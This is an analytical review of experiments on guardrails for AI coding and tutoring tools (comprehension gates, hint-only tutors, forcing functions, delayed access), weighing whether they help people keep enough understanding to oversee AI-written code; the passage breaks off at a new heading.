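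Guardrails can also leave people too little to work out for themselves. Researchers who design group work for students use the term "overscripting" for instructions so detailed that students follow them instead of reasoning. Sankaranarayanan applies the term to unrestricted AI, since a complete solution and an "accept" button leave nothing for a novice to work out. This stretches the original meaning, but the comparison is reasonable, and the term fits some guardrails at least as well. A review form that lists every question to ask may help a reviewer catch more bugs this week, but it gives the reviewer no practice in deciding what to ask.

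Whether a step helps also depends on who takes it. Support that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful for people who know more, because they have to attend to guidance they don't need. This is called the expertise reversal effect. A novice might learn a lot from explaining `await`, while a developer who has written dozens of functions like the one for the enrolment button probably gains nothing from explaining it again.

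### Fading, and what a team should withdraw

The standard answer to these problems is fading, which means gradually withdrawing support or constraints as a learner improves. A tutor might begin with a fully worked example, then leave out the last step, then more steps, until the student solves the whole problem alone. This keeps beginners from being overwhelmed without making more advanced students sit through help they no longer need.

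An experiment with close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students supports the related idea of matching difficulty to the learner. According to The Hechinger Report, all of them learned Python with the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and the other half got problems chosen by the system based on their progress. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. Both groups had the same restriction on answers, so the result doesn't show whether the restriction itself helped.

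Fading is harder to apply to coding agents than it sounds, because the help and the constraint are separate. In a classroom, teachers usually fade their own help. With a coding agent, the agent does the work and the gate limits what the developer may accept from it. If a team removes the gate once people pass it easily but keeps the agent, those people get more help than before. This may be sensible if the gate no longer teaches them anything, but it is close to the reverse of what fading is meant to achieve. To fade the help, the team would have to give people some tasks with less AI or none.

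Whether developers start with a restricted or an unrestricted agent may also matter. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on cognitive offloading, summarises earlier findings that people offload more than they need to, and more still if they were previously allowed to offload. Developers who start with an unrestricted agent may therefore keep relying on it after a team introduces limits. This is a reason to start new staff with a restricted agent, though the findings come from simple laboratory tasks.

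### Did a hint-only tutor produce a gain?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known test of a guardrail on generative AI. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their textbook and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints, not answers.

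The scores below are the control group's averages and the researchers' estimates for the other two groups.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-only tutor | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-only tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The hint-only tutor therefore avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm to exam scores but produced no measurable gain. The margin of error runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two, so a large benefit is unlikely.

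The guardrail did well compared with unrestricted AI, but the result is rather disappointing compared with a textbook. Students with the guardrail solved far more practice problems than students with a textbook, but did no better on the exam. This is close to what the guidance hypothesis predicts.

The restriction on answers may not fully explain the difference between the two tools either. Teachers had supplied the hint-only tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked whether students did worse on exam questions when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. They found little sign of this for the chatbot's reasoning errors, which were by far its most common kind. The students' most frequent message was "What is the answer?",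 and the researchers concluded that copying caused most of the harm. They are probably right, but giving both tools the solutions would have been a cleaner test.

The students were poor judges of the effect. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-only tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. Developers who say that a guardrail has taught them a lot may be making the same mistake.

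Students can make real gains while using a restricted AI tutor. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor set to coach them rather than give answers. Their mathematics scores improved by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small effect reflects the exercises and tutoring together, so how much the restriction contributed is unknown.

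Requiring correct answers may not be enough to produce learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students who practised mathematics on a computer. Requiring three correct answers in a row led more students to reach that goal, but did not by itself improve their results on a later test. The AI tutor helped most clearly just after a mistake, when it made the student's next attempt more likely to be right. Combining the tutor with the requirement gave the most promising results on the later test, although they were only marginally significant. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the value of such tutors depends on turning mistakes into opportunities to learn. A comprehension gate that only marks an answer wrong and asks for another would miss that opportunity.

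### Showing the answer does not always do harm

A programming experiment complicates the picture. In *The Right Kind of Help*, Ghosh, Malva and colleagues (2025) gave 398 Estonian pupils aged 9 to 15 puzzles in which they moved a character through a maze by arranging blocks of code. Three groups could ask for help at any time, and the software also offered it after three wrong attempts in a row. One group received corrected code that they could accept with one click, another got a quiz in which they filled a gap in the code, and the third got a quiz about how to plan a solution. A fourth group got no help. At least a week later, all four groups worked on harder puzzles without help.

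| Help in the first session | Success with help | Success later, all puzzles | Success later, new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 61% | 26% |
| Corrected code | 97% | 63% | 31% |
| Quiz on the code | 87% | 62% | 36% |
| Quiz on planning | 86% | 63% | 36% |

All three kinds of help improved the first session, and none made a significant difference later. The pupils who had accepted corrected code did no worse than those who had worked alone, which suggests that giving people answers doesn't always harm their learning. One possible reason is that this software offered corrections only after the pupils had made an attempt, while the Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying anything. Another is that the pupils had only one 50-minute lesson in which to become dependent on the help.

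The quiz groups scored higher on new kinds of puzzle, as the generation effect and self-explanation would predict. If it held up, this would be the most valuable result for oversight, because it concerns skill and not just familiarity. But there were only three such puzzles, and the differences were not statistically significant, so Ghosh and colleagues rightly call for caution.

People who choose their own help may not choose the most useful kind. *Plan More, Debug Less* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 102 students in an online master's course who could request up to five AI hints per programming question. Students who requested planning hints tended to get higher grades, but the group as a whole requested more debugging hints (411) than planning hints (258). On harder questions, students requested even more debugging hints but no more planning hints. Students who were already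 stronger requested more planning hints, so the hints may not have caused the higher grades. Requiring people to plan before they code might still be worthwhile, because many seem to skip planning when a problem gets difficult.

### What the theories predict for each guardrail

These theories lead to fairly specific expectations about the guardrails on coding tools, which experiments with programmers can confirm or contradict.

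| Guardrail | Expected effect on the person |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or file permissions | None directly, but they make it safe to learn from mistakes |
| Automatic tests | Some skill at debugging if the person diagnoses the failures, and almost none if the agent does |
| Approval prompt | Very little, since the person produces and explains nothing |
| Plan approval or code review | Better understanding if the person has to predict or justify something, and little if they only read |
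| Multiple-choice comprehension gate | Probably a modest improvement in understanding |
| Comprehension gate with open questions | Better understanding of the code in question, with uncertain retention |
| Writing part of the code by hand | Better memory of that part, and perhaps some skill |

The prediction about approval prompts is the most likely to be right, because none of these theories gives a reason to expect people to learn from approving or rejecting harmless commands. The prediction about tests is more useful in practice, because the same test can have opposite effects on the developer depending on whether the developer or the agent sees the failure first. A team could keep all its tests and have the agent stop and show the developer some of the failures before fixing them.

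The effects of comprehension gates are harder to predict. Research on self-explanation suggests that gates should help, and the picture-copying experiment suggests that merely expecting one may help too. But the hint-only tutor suggests that a gate will mostly prevent learning losses, and the expertise reversal effect implies that gates will become less useful as people improve. A gate should therefore help most when a developer first works in an unfamiliar part of the code. A gate on every change should gradually become a nuisance to the people who pass it most easily.

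## Does having to explain AI code before accepting it build understanding?

Having to explain AI code before accepting it probably builds some understanding, at least among novices and for code they have just explained. The most direct test is Sankaranarayanan's experiment with the enrolment function, in which novices who had to explain AI-written code before accepting it were far better at repairing it than novices with unrestricted AI. But the novices who explained the code were repeatedly asked about the thing that later broke, and they took the repair test right afterward. The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether having to explain code builds skill that carries over to other programs.

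### How the gate worked

Sankaranarayanan recruited 53 undergraduates in computing and related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. All could write a loop and a function in JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. In a two-hour remote session, they built a course scheduler in React and then had to repair it. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. One group worked by hand with the official documentation, another had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a sidebar of the code editor, and the third had the same model behind a comprehension gate, which the paper calls an Explanation Gate.

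In the unrestricted group, clicking "Apply" immediately merged Claude's code into the participant's file. In the gated group, a plugin called VibeCheck held the code back when the participant clicked "Apply". A window then opened over the editor with an instruction to explain the code's "causal logic" and the question "How does it handle state updates?" State is the data a program is working with at a given moment, such as the list of courses a student has chosen.

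The participant typed an answer, and VibeCheck sent it to a second AI model, GPT-4o, which scored it from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan chose a judge from a different company because models tend to give higher scores to text in their own style. The scale comes from the SOLO taxonomy, which teachers use to grade how well a student connects ideas. An answer that only restated the code's purpose scored 1. One that explained how the parts work together scored 3, the pass mark, and one that covered unusual cases or effects on the wider design scored 5.

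The paper gives sample answers for the enrolment button. A failing answer begins "I added a button so that when you click it" and then says that the course is added to the list. A passing one explains why the program has to `await` the database's response.

If the participant failed, the window stayed locked and showed a hint, for instance that they had mentioned state but had not explained what makes it update. The judge had instructions not to reveal the answer. The participant kept trying until they passed, and could then merge the code.

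This gate was therefore partly a tutor. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the hints, so a tool that asked the same question without hints might help much less.

### What the gate cost and what it gained

Participants had up to 90 minutes to build the scheduler, and an automated test then checked 12 features, such as whether the search box worked and whether the program detected overlapping classes. Sankaranarayanan then immediately took away the AI and broke the enrolment function. Participants had 30 minutes to work out why courses were vanishing and fix the code.

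| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average program score (out of 100) | 65.2 | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the program without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate did not noticeably harm the programs. The two AI groups differed by 3.3 points, which chance could easily produce. But the gate made the work take a third longer. Most of the extra time went to the gate, which took the typical participant 14.2 minutes, or roughly two minutes for each piece of code.

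The gated group still finished about 24 minutes before the people working by hand, so Sankaranarayanan argues that the AI's speed largely offset the time the gate added. But a team that already uses AI will compare the gate with the way it works now, and for that team a third more time is a lot.

In the repair phase, the success rate was 38.5 percentage points higher in the AI group with the gate than in the AI group without it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 63. The gate very probably helped these people, but the benefit could be modest or very large. The result also depends on a few people. If four of the 16 who succeeded with the gate had failed, the interval would have included zero.

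If the gated group would otherwise have performed like the unrestricted group, about six of its 26 members would have fixed the program without the gate, ten fixed it because of the gate, and ten failed despite it. According to the paper, everyone with AI had a working enrolment feature before the repair phase, so the ten who failed had presumably explained it well enough to satisfy the judge, yet they couldn't repair it in half an hour. A team that took a pass as proof of understanding would have been wrong about more than a third of the gated group.

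The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 13.8 for the three groups together, which measures how far the counts are from what equal ability would produce. Forty of the 78 participants succeeded, so equal ability would mean about 13.33 successes and 12.67 failures in each group. Squaring each difference between the actual and expected counts, dividing by the expected count and adding the six results gives 12.7, not 13.8. The mistake is harmless, because groups of equal ability would produce a value as large as 12.7 less than 0.2% of the time.

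### The comparison with working by hand

The gated group's success rate was 7.7 points lower than that of the people who worked by hand. The interval runs from 33 points lower to 18 points higher, which is too wide to show whether the gate fully preserved competence.

The practical case for the gate is still fairly strong. People who used it produced much better programs in less time, and most of them could still repair what they had made. For a team that has to deliver software, the gate is a better choice than banning AI.

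But it isn't clear that the two groups faced equally hard repairs. Sankaranarayanan reports that people working by hand met only 42% of the requirements before time ran out, so they probably had less code to search. The paper confirms a working enrolment feature only for the two AI groups, so we don't know what some of the others were repairing. Sankaranarayanan also describes inserting the fault with a patch, a file that changes particular lines of code. One patch is unlikely to fit 78 different programs, so the fault may have differed from person to person.

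The paper also assumes that programs in the AI groups once contained the `await` and the lines that undo a failed save, because those programs had passed the automated test. But none of the 12 checks, as the paper describes them, involves a slow or failed save. Some programs could have passed without those lines, in which case their owners would have been writing them for the first time rather than restoring code they had once accepted.

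### Did the question give away the bug?

The gate always included a question about state updates, and the planted bug was in how the program updated its state. The sample answer that earns a 3 explains why the program has to wait for the database, and the one that earns a 5 describes undoing the display when a save fails. Sankaranarayanan later removed both the wait and the undo step from the code.

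So the gated group may have understood the program better, or may only have had a good idea of where to look. Of the gated participants who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan takes this as support for the gate, but participants would also say this if the gate had worked as a hint. Unrestricted users mostly searched the visible parts of the page instead of the code that accesses the database. They may not have understood that code, or they may have had no reason to suspect it.

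The result still has some value. Much of a good reviewer's skill is knowing where faults tend to occur, so learning to distrust state updates is useful. The participants also had to write the fix themselves, which takes more than knowing where the fault is. But a team can't write its questions around bugs it hasn't seen, so the gate has little value for oversight if it only helps with faults that its question mentions.

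Testing a second fault in another part of the program would have settled much of this. For example, it could have been a small error in the scheduler's code for distinguishing overlapping classes from back-to-back ones, which has little to do with waiting for a database. If the gated group had repaired that fault more often too, the hint explanation would look much weaker.

Sankaranarayanan chose a fault in the participants' own code so that the test would measure how well they understood that code, not their general debugging ability. This is a sensible way to measure understanding, but it doesn't test skill or retention.

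### Explaining, or just slowing down?

The gated group spent 16 minutes longer on the project than the unrestricted group, and some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The paper reports that "active thinking" rose from 18.5 to 36.3 minutes, but it counts all time spent in the gate as active thinking, so most of the increase follows from that definition.

To rule out friction alone as the explanation, the experiment needed a group that waited as long as the gated group but explained nothing. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) gave one group a matched delay in an experiment on essay writing, so such a control is feasible.

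Friction may have some effect even when people don't have to explain the code. Olatunji, Klein and Djire (2026), in *Do Not Copy/Paste*, had an AI assistant put invisible characters into its code, so the code looked normal but often failed to run when pasted. In a pilot with 18 people, those who faced this barrier rated their understanding at 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5 on two tasks, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 for those who did not. People are poor judges of their own understanding, and the barrier did more than make them wait, since they had to edit and resubmit code. But the pilot makes it plausible that part of VibeCheck's benefit came from getting people to look at the code at all.

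Similarly, one of Sankaranarayanan's participants said they had planned to click "Apply" and move on, but realised on seeing the window that "I didn't actually know why the state was updating". Reading the code properly might have been enough for them to understand it. Research on self-explanation gives good reason to expect that explaining the code adds to the benefit of reading it, but this experiment can't show how much.

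### What people did when the gate stopped them

The gate stopped people 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each. They wrote 412 explanations, an average of 2.4 per stop, and about half of the stops ended on the second attempt.

Most of the rejected answers (62%) just repeated the request the person had typed to Claude, or the names in the code, without saying what caused what. People typically gave a better explanation after the judge's first hint, and Sankaranarayanan sees this as the moment when they started to think about the code.

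That may be right, but someone can also pass on the second attempt by adding the hint's terms to the old answer. If the hint asks about the "dependency array", a part of React that controls when a piece of code runs again, an answer that mentions the dependency array will look better whether or not its writer knows what one is. The number of attempts doesn't show whether someone understood the hint or only repeated its terms. A comparison of how many attempts people needed at their first and sixth stops would be more informative, but an overall average doesn't provide that.

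At least one participant, P-55, got around the explanation requirement. According to the paper, P-55 gave tautological explanations, finished a program that scored 82, and then failed the repair. The window stayed locked when an explanation scored low, so the judge presumably accepted some weak answers from P-55.

Participants could easily have cheated by asking Claude, which was open in the sidebar, to explain its own code. The paper mentions blocking pasted text only for the group that worked by hand, so the others may have been able to paste in Claude's answer. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) warns against generic questions about why code works, because students can have a chatbot answer them. It recommends questions about a particular run of the program, such as what value a variable will take next. VibeCheck used the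 same question for everyone at every stop, so participants could also learn what kind of answer would pass.

In a survey after the session, 72% of the gated group said they had initially found the gate annoying or an obstacle. Participants in a paid study have to put up with this, but developers at work can argue with their manager or find a way round the tool. Sankaranarayanan suggests gradually removing the gate as people improve, which should reduce the annoyance, but has not tested this.

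VibeCheck also depended on people accepting code in pieces. A current coding agent could probably write the whole scheduler at once, and it edits files directly, so there may be no "Apply" button to intercept. The gate would then have to move to the pull request, where people would explain one large change. That may teach them much less than explaining seven small ones.

### How good is the judge?

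VibeCheck's rubric scored answers on how well they connected the parts of the code, but did not explicitly require them to be correct. Someone might write that `await` makes the program update the screen first and contact the database later. This answer relates two parts of the program, as a score of 3 requires, but gets their order wrong. GPT-4o may well have rejected such answers anyway, since its instructions were to evaluate whether the student "truly understands" the code.

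*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) also describes the SOLO taxonomy as difficult to apply, because a grader has to judge correctness and ambiguity as well as depth. It describes an alternative in which an AI model writes code from the student's explanation, and tests check whether that code does the same job as the original. This catches wrong explanations, but it can't distinguish a student who lists what every line does from one who understands how the lines work together.

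Other evidence suggests that AI judges are least reliable where a comprehension gate would most depend on them. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), AI and human graders agreed less as the questions became more cognitively demanding, although a structured rubric improved agreement. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports this bias in physics. A gate might similarly hold up a developer who understands the code but writes poor English, and let through a fluent writer who doesn't understand it.

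AI questioning can work better when it goes on for longer. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a university course in which an AI examiner questioned students for 16 minutes about code they had submitted. The scores separated students whom the course's automatic tests could not tell apart. They were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with students' performance across their degree. The examiner was meant to grade students, not train them, and it has not yet been compared with human examiners. Still, a gate that asked follow-up questions would probably be harder to bluff through than one that accepts a sentence or two, though it would also take more time.

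### The six who succeeded without a gate

Six people with unrestricted AI repaired the program. They had asked Claude for an explanation 4.2 times on average during the session, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. Sankaranarayanan says the six treated the AI as a consultant and the others treated it as a contractor, and concludes that VibeCheck forces people who would treat it as a contractor to treat it as a consultant.

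This goes too far, because the six asked for explanations, whereas the gated group had to write them. The six also chose to ask, so they may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, asking for explanations did not clearly help.

A revised version of the paper cites Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment as direct evidence that how people use AI, not their access to it, determines what they learn. But the programmers in that experiment had also chosen how to work. The revision also wrongly gives the score of those who asked only about concepts as 65% to 86%, when the 86% came from a different group of two people.

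The random assignment to the gate is much better evidence than anything the six did. But the six do show that some people don't need a gate, and a team that imposes one on everybody will make those people spend a third more time for something they already do.

### A flawed measure of "debt"

The revised paper also says that the gate reduced "epistemic debt" by 41.7 points, from 69.3 to 27.6. Epistemic debt is Sankaranarayanan's name for code that someone has but does not understand, which is close to cognitive debt. The figure comes from subtracting the percentage of a group that repaired the program from the group's average program score:

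- Unrestricted AI: 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3
- AI with the gate: 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6

The repair rates are clearer on their own. The subtraction makes little sense, because it subtracts a share of people from a share of features. For the group that worked by hand, it gives 65.2 − 69.2, or a debt of −4. A tool that wrote worse code would also appear to reduce the debt, because it would lower the program score, and 3.3 of the 41.7 points come from the gated group's slightly worse programs.

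Some of the paper's other numbers are also inconsistent. Twelve equally weighted checks can produce scores such as 75, 83.3, 91.7 and 100, but the five participants it describes individually scored 72, 82, 90, 95 and 98. The group that worked by hand met 42% of the requirements by one measure and 65.2% by another. The paper also reports 72% of 26 people and 64% of 16, neither of which is a whole number of people.

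These problems may have innocent explanations, such as partial credit or skipped survey questions. None of them changes the repair counts, which the main result is based on. But there are enough of them that a team should want to see the result repeated before redesigning its workflow around it.

### Replications and replies

Nobody seems to have published a replication, though one would be fairly easy to run because Sankaranarayanan has released the plugin, the tasks and the study protocol. Oertel and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026 and described the evidence on cognitive debt in software development as scarce. None of the experiments they listed tested a comprehension gate. The first version of Sankaranarayanan's paper carried the header of the 2026 Learning at Scale conference, but the conference's *Full Research Papers* list, which also covers works in progress and demonstrations,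 does not include it.

*Epistemological Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper on developers who depend on AI, comes closest to a reply. It proposes a test of its central prediction, including the controls a study would need and the results that would disprove the prediction. It also distinguishes measures that build comprehension from those that only limit the damage when comprehension is missing. Under this distinction, VibeCheck is an attempt to build comprehension.

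Experienced developers would be the most useful people to test next. Sankaranarayanan accepts that a gate might only burden them, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. The revised paper takes a more optimistic view, citing highly skilled management consultants who also relied too much on AI. That suggests experts have the same problem as novices, but it isn't evidence that explaining code to a chatbot would solve it.

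## Which other ways of making people think first have been tested?

Researchers have tried making people wait for an AI's answer, attempt the task first, solve puzzles about generated code and question the AI's plan. Some of these steps help people avoid the AI's mistakes while using it. It is much less clear whether they make anyone better at working without AI, because few experiments have tested that and most were small. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from thinking and how much from waiting.

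### Interrupting a snap decision

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a snap decision and makes the person reason about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

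Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one, so the forcing steps probably made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

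Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing steps. Their experiment doesn't show that making people decide first works better than making them wait half a minute, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

A wait might work because it makes relying on the AI less convenient. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the ease of accepting the answer. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. The researchers varied the effort and benefits of engaging with the explanations, and found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. On this view, a team can get people to check more by making checking easier as well as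 by making it harder to accept the AI's answer.

The meal experiment offers mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, though it is often cited for showing this. Participants rated the forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The experiment showed more clearly that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a team that chose its guardrails by user satisfaction could easily pick a bad one.

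A forcing step may also help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% with a forcing step in the first group, and from 3% to 6% in the second, which could be chance. But when the researchers counted only the choice of ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points, so this experiment doesn't show that a forcing step doesn't help the second group.

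The AI was present throughout, so the experiment can't show whether anyone learned about nutrition. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes three other experiments on nutrition decisions, in which Gajos and coauthors tested whether people learned. People learned more when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, because they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

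### Seven things to do with generated code

Kazemitabaar and colleagues designed seven steps that a student had to complete before using code from an AI.

| Technique | What the student had to do |
|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Type over every line while reading explanations of it |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Put scrambled lines of code in the right order |
| Verify-and-Review | Find and fix three or four errors planted by the AI |
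| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Write the code from an outline in ordinary language |
| Explain-Before-Usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Choose what the program should do next, then see the line that does it |
| Trace-and-Predict | Step through the program and predict the values of its variables |

They tested these on 82 undergraduates from one data structures course. Each technique had a group of 10 or 11 students, and an eighth group received only the code with an explanation. The students solved four problems with AI, then wrote two programs without it, both close variants of problems they had just solved.

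Students who had received the code with no required step averaged 31.5 out of 100 on the unassisted test. Lead-and-Reveal students averaged 58.3, and the group that solved puzzles and the group that traced the program both averaged 54.1. These differences are large, but the groups were small and scores varied widely within each one. Because the researchers were making seven comparisons, they counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.7% of the time. For the difference between Lead-and-Reveal and no required step, the probability was 5.8%. The researchers estimated that a reliable test would have needed 153 students.

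The results still help identify which techniques deserve a larger experiment, and retyping probably isn't one of them. It took students about 17 minutes, compared with 15 for Lead-and-Reveal and 10 with no required step, but it did not produce one of the three highest scores. Retyping didn't help in the Trio experiment either.

More surprisingly, Explain-Before-Usage, which had people answer questions about the code, was not in the top three either. It is the closest of the seven to a comprehension gate like VibeCheck, although it asked about specific parts of the code and revealed the answer after three failed attempts. Its lower rank is weak evidence because the groups were so small, but it is a reason not to assume that explaining finished code is the best form of engagement. Buçinca's meal experiment doesn't support explanation in particular, because none of its forcing steps required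 people to explain why they accepted or rejected advice. Kazemitabaar and colleagues incorrectly say that the steps did.

Lead-and-Reveal differs from an explanation gate mainly in its timing. Students have to think about the next step before they see the code for it, so they can't just describe what is on the screen. For the enrolment button, students might have to choose what should happen after the course appears in the list, and see the line containing `await` only after choosing "wait for the database to confirm". But timing can't be all that matters, because students using Trace-and-Predict did nearly as well even though they saw the whole program first. Both techniques make students predict something and find out whether they were right. That may matter more than timing, though the experiment wasn't designed to isolate its effect.

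In a second study, 42 students each tried improved versions of these two techniques and plain AI output. With Lead-and-Reveal, the students judged more accurately how well they could write similar code without AI, and their mental workload did not increase. More accurate self-assessment could help oversight, since a reviewer who knows that they don't understand something can ask for help. But self-assessment can become more accurate either because people get better or because they become more modest, so this result doesn't show that the students became more skilled.

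### Is it the thinking or the waiting?

Most of these steps also take extra time, so some of the benefit may come from slowing down, as with VibeCheck. Su and colleagues used the matched delay in their essay-writing experiment to check for this.

Their 398 participants wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Some had no AI, and others had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. In a third group, which the researchers call Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot at first acted only as a tutor. It would write text only after the participant's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. An AI model checked the draft, and a circle on the screen showed how close the participant was to unlocking the feature.

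The matched-delay group also started with the tutor, but their drafts didn't affect when it would start writing for them. The researchers paired each person with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group and copied that person's timing. If someone had unlocked direct writing after nine minutes, their partner would also get it after nine minutes, even with an empty page. The partner would have waited just as long without having to come up with an argument. If the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between them must come from the requirement to engage.

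Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Looking for such flaws is fairly close to what an overseer does, although the participants had the sources in front of them and had just spent 20 to 30 minutes with them.

| | Chatbot from the start | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched delay |
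|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Time spent writing | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People using Engage-to-Unlock judged the passages almost five minutes sooner than people who had the chatbot from the start, with similar accuracy. They were not significantly better at finding flaws, but when they found one, they named its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the other group.

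Su and colleagues suggest that the people with unrestricted access had put off some of their thinking and had to catch up later. This is hard to accept because the group without AI did all their own thinking while writing, yet took 21 minutes to judge the passages, nearly as long as the people with unrestricted access. Engage-to-Unlock users may have judged faster because they had already spent longer on their essays and wanted to finish. The matched-delay group wrote for just as long and then judged more slowly, which counts against that explanation, but only if the two groups were comparable.

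The researchers randomly assigned people to the first three groups, but recruited the matched-delay group separately once they had unlocking times to copy. The later recruits may therefore have differed from the earlier ones in ways nobody measured. The matching was also imperfect. Of the 94 people in the matched-delay group, 34 never gained access to direct writing before submitting their essays. Twelve finished early, eight were matched with people who had never unlocked it, and a timer fault blocked it for the other 14.

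The comparison gives only weak evidence that engagement has an effect beyond that of delay. The two groups spent about the same time writing, copied similar amounts of text, reported similar effort and correctly diagnosed almost the same share of flaws. People who had to engage sent more messages and judged the passages three minutes faster. This experiment gives a team no reason to prefer the more complicated design if it cares only about how many flaws its reviewers catch.

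The experiment also can't show that the delay caused the benefit, because both groups had a tutor that the standard chatbot group lacked. About four-fifths of the messages in the Engage-to-Unlock group went to the tutor, and fewer than half of the people who unlocked direct writing ever asked for it. Much of the experiment therefore tested a tutoring chatbot rather than a lock.

When to delay access to AI may also depend on the deadline. Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early access to AI improved people's critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when they had enough time. A developer fixing a broken enrolment system during registration week probably shouldn't have to earn access to the agent.

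In a coding version of Engage-to-Unlock, the agent could answer questions from the start but refuse to edit files until the developer had written down what the enrolment function should do if a save fails. It is unclear whether this would work as well as it does for essays, because drafting an argument is most of the work of a short essay, while writing a sentence about failed saves leaves nearly all of the programming to the agent.

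### A first attempt doesn't stop people from following the AI

Someone who has already formed a view should be harder to mislead. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task that resembles code review. In an online graduate data science course, 97 students compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author fix it. One group worked alone, another could open a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and the third wrote their own hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised.

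Students who tried first failed to identify any of the mistakes in 12.5% of their final hints, compared with 25% for students who could open the AI's hint at any time and 45% for those working alone. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that the AI's hints helped than that delaying them did.

In the first week, the typical student who had to try first spent 28 minutes on the activity, compared with 11 or 12 minutes in the other groups. By the second week, the gap had shrunk to two or three minutes. The students had either become more efficient or started putting less effort into a first attempt they knew they would revise. The second possibility is a concern for a team that plans to require a first attempt every day.

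Trying first also did not protect students from the AI's influence. About 39% of the students who tried first made at least one change that worsened their hint, such as giving away the full solution after GPT-4's hint had done so. One removed a correct suggestion, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it. Students in both AI groups struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, including easy ones. For example, one program rounded its results to five decimal places although the assignment said not to round, and most students didn't notice.

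These mistakes matter most for oversight, because an overseer helps mainly by finding what the AI overlooked. Asking people to record their own findings separately from the AI's might work better than asking them to revise a single answer, because they would be less likely to lose a correct finding.

### Questioning the plan

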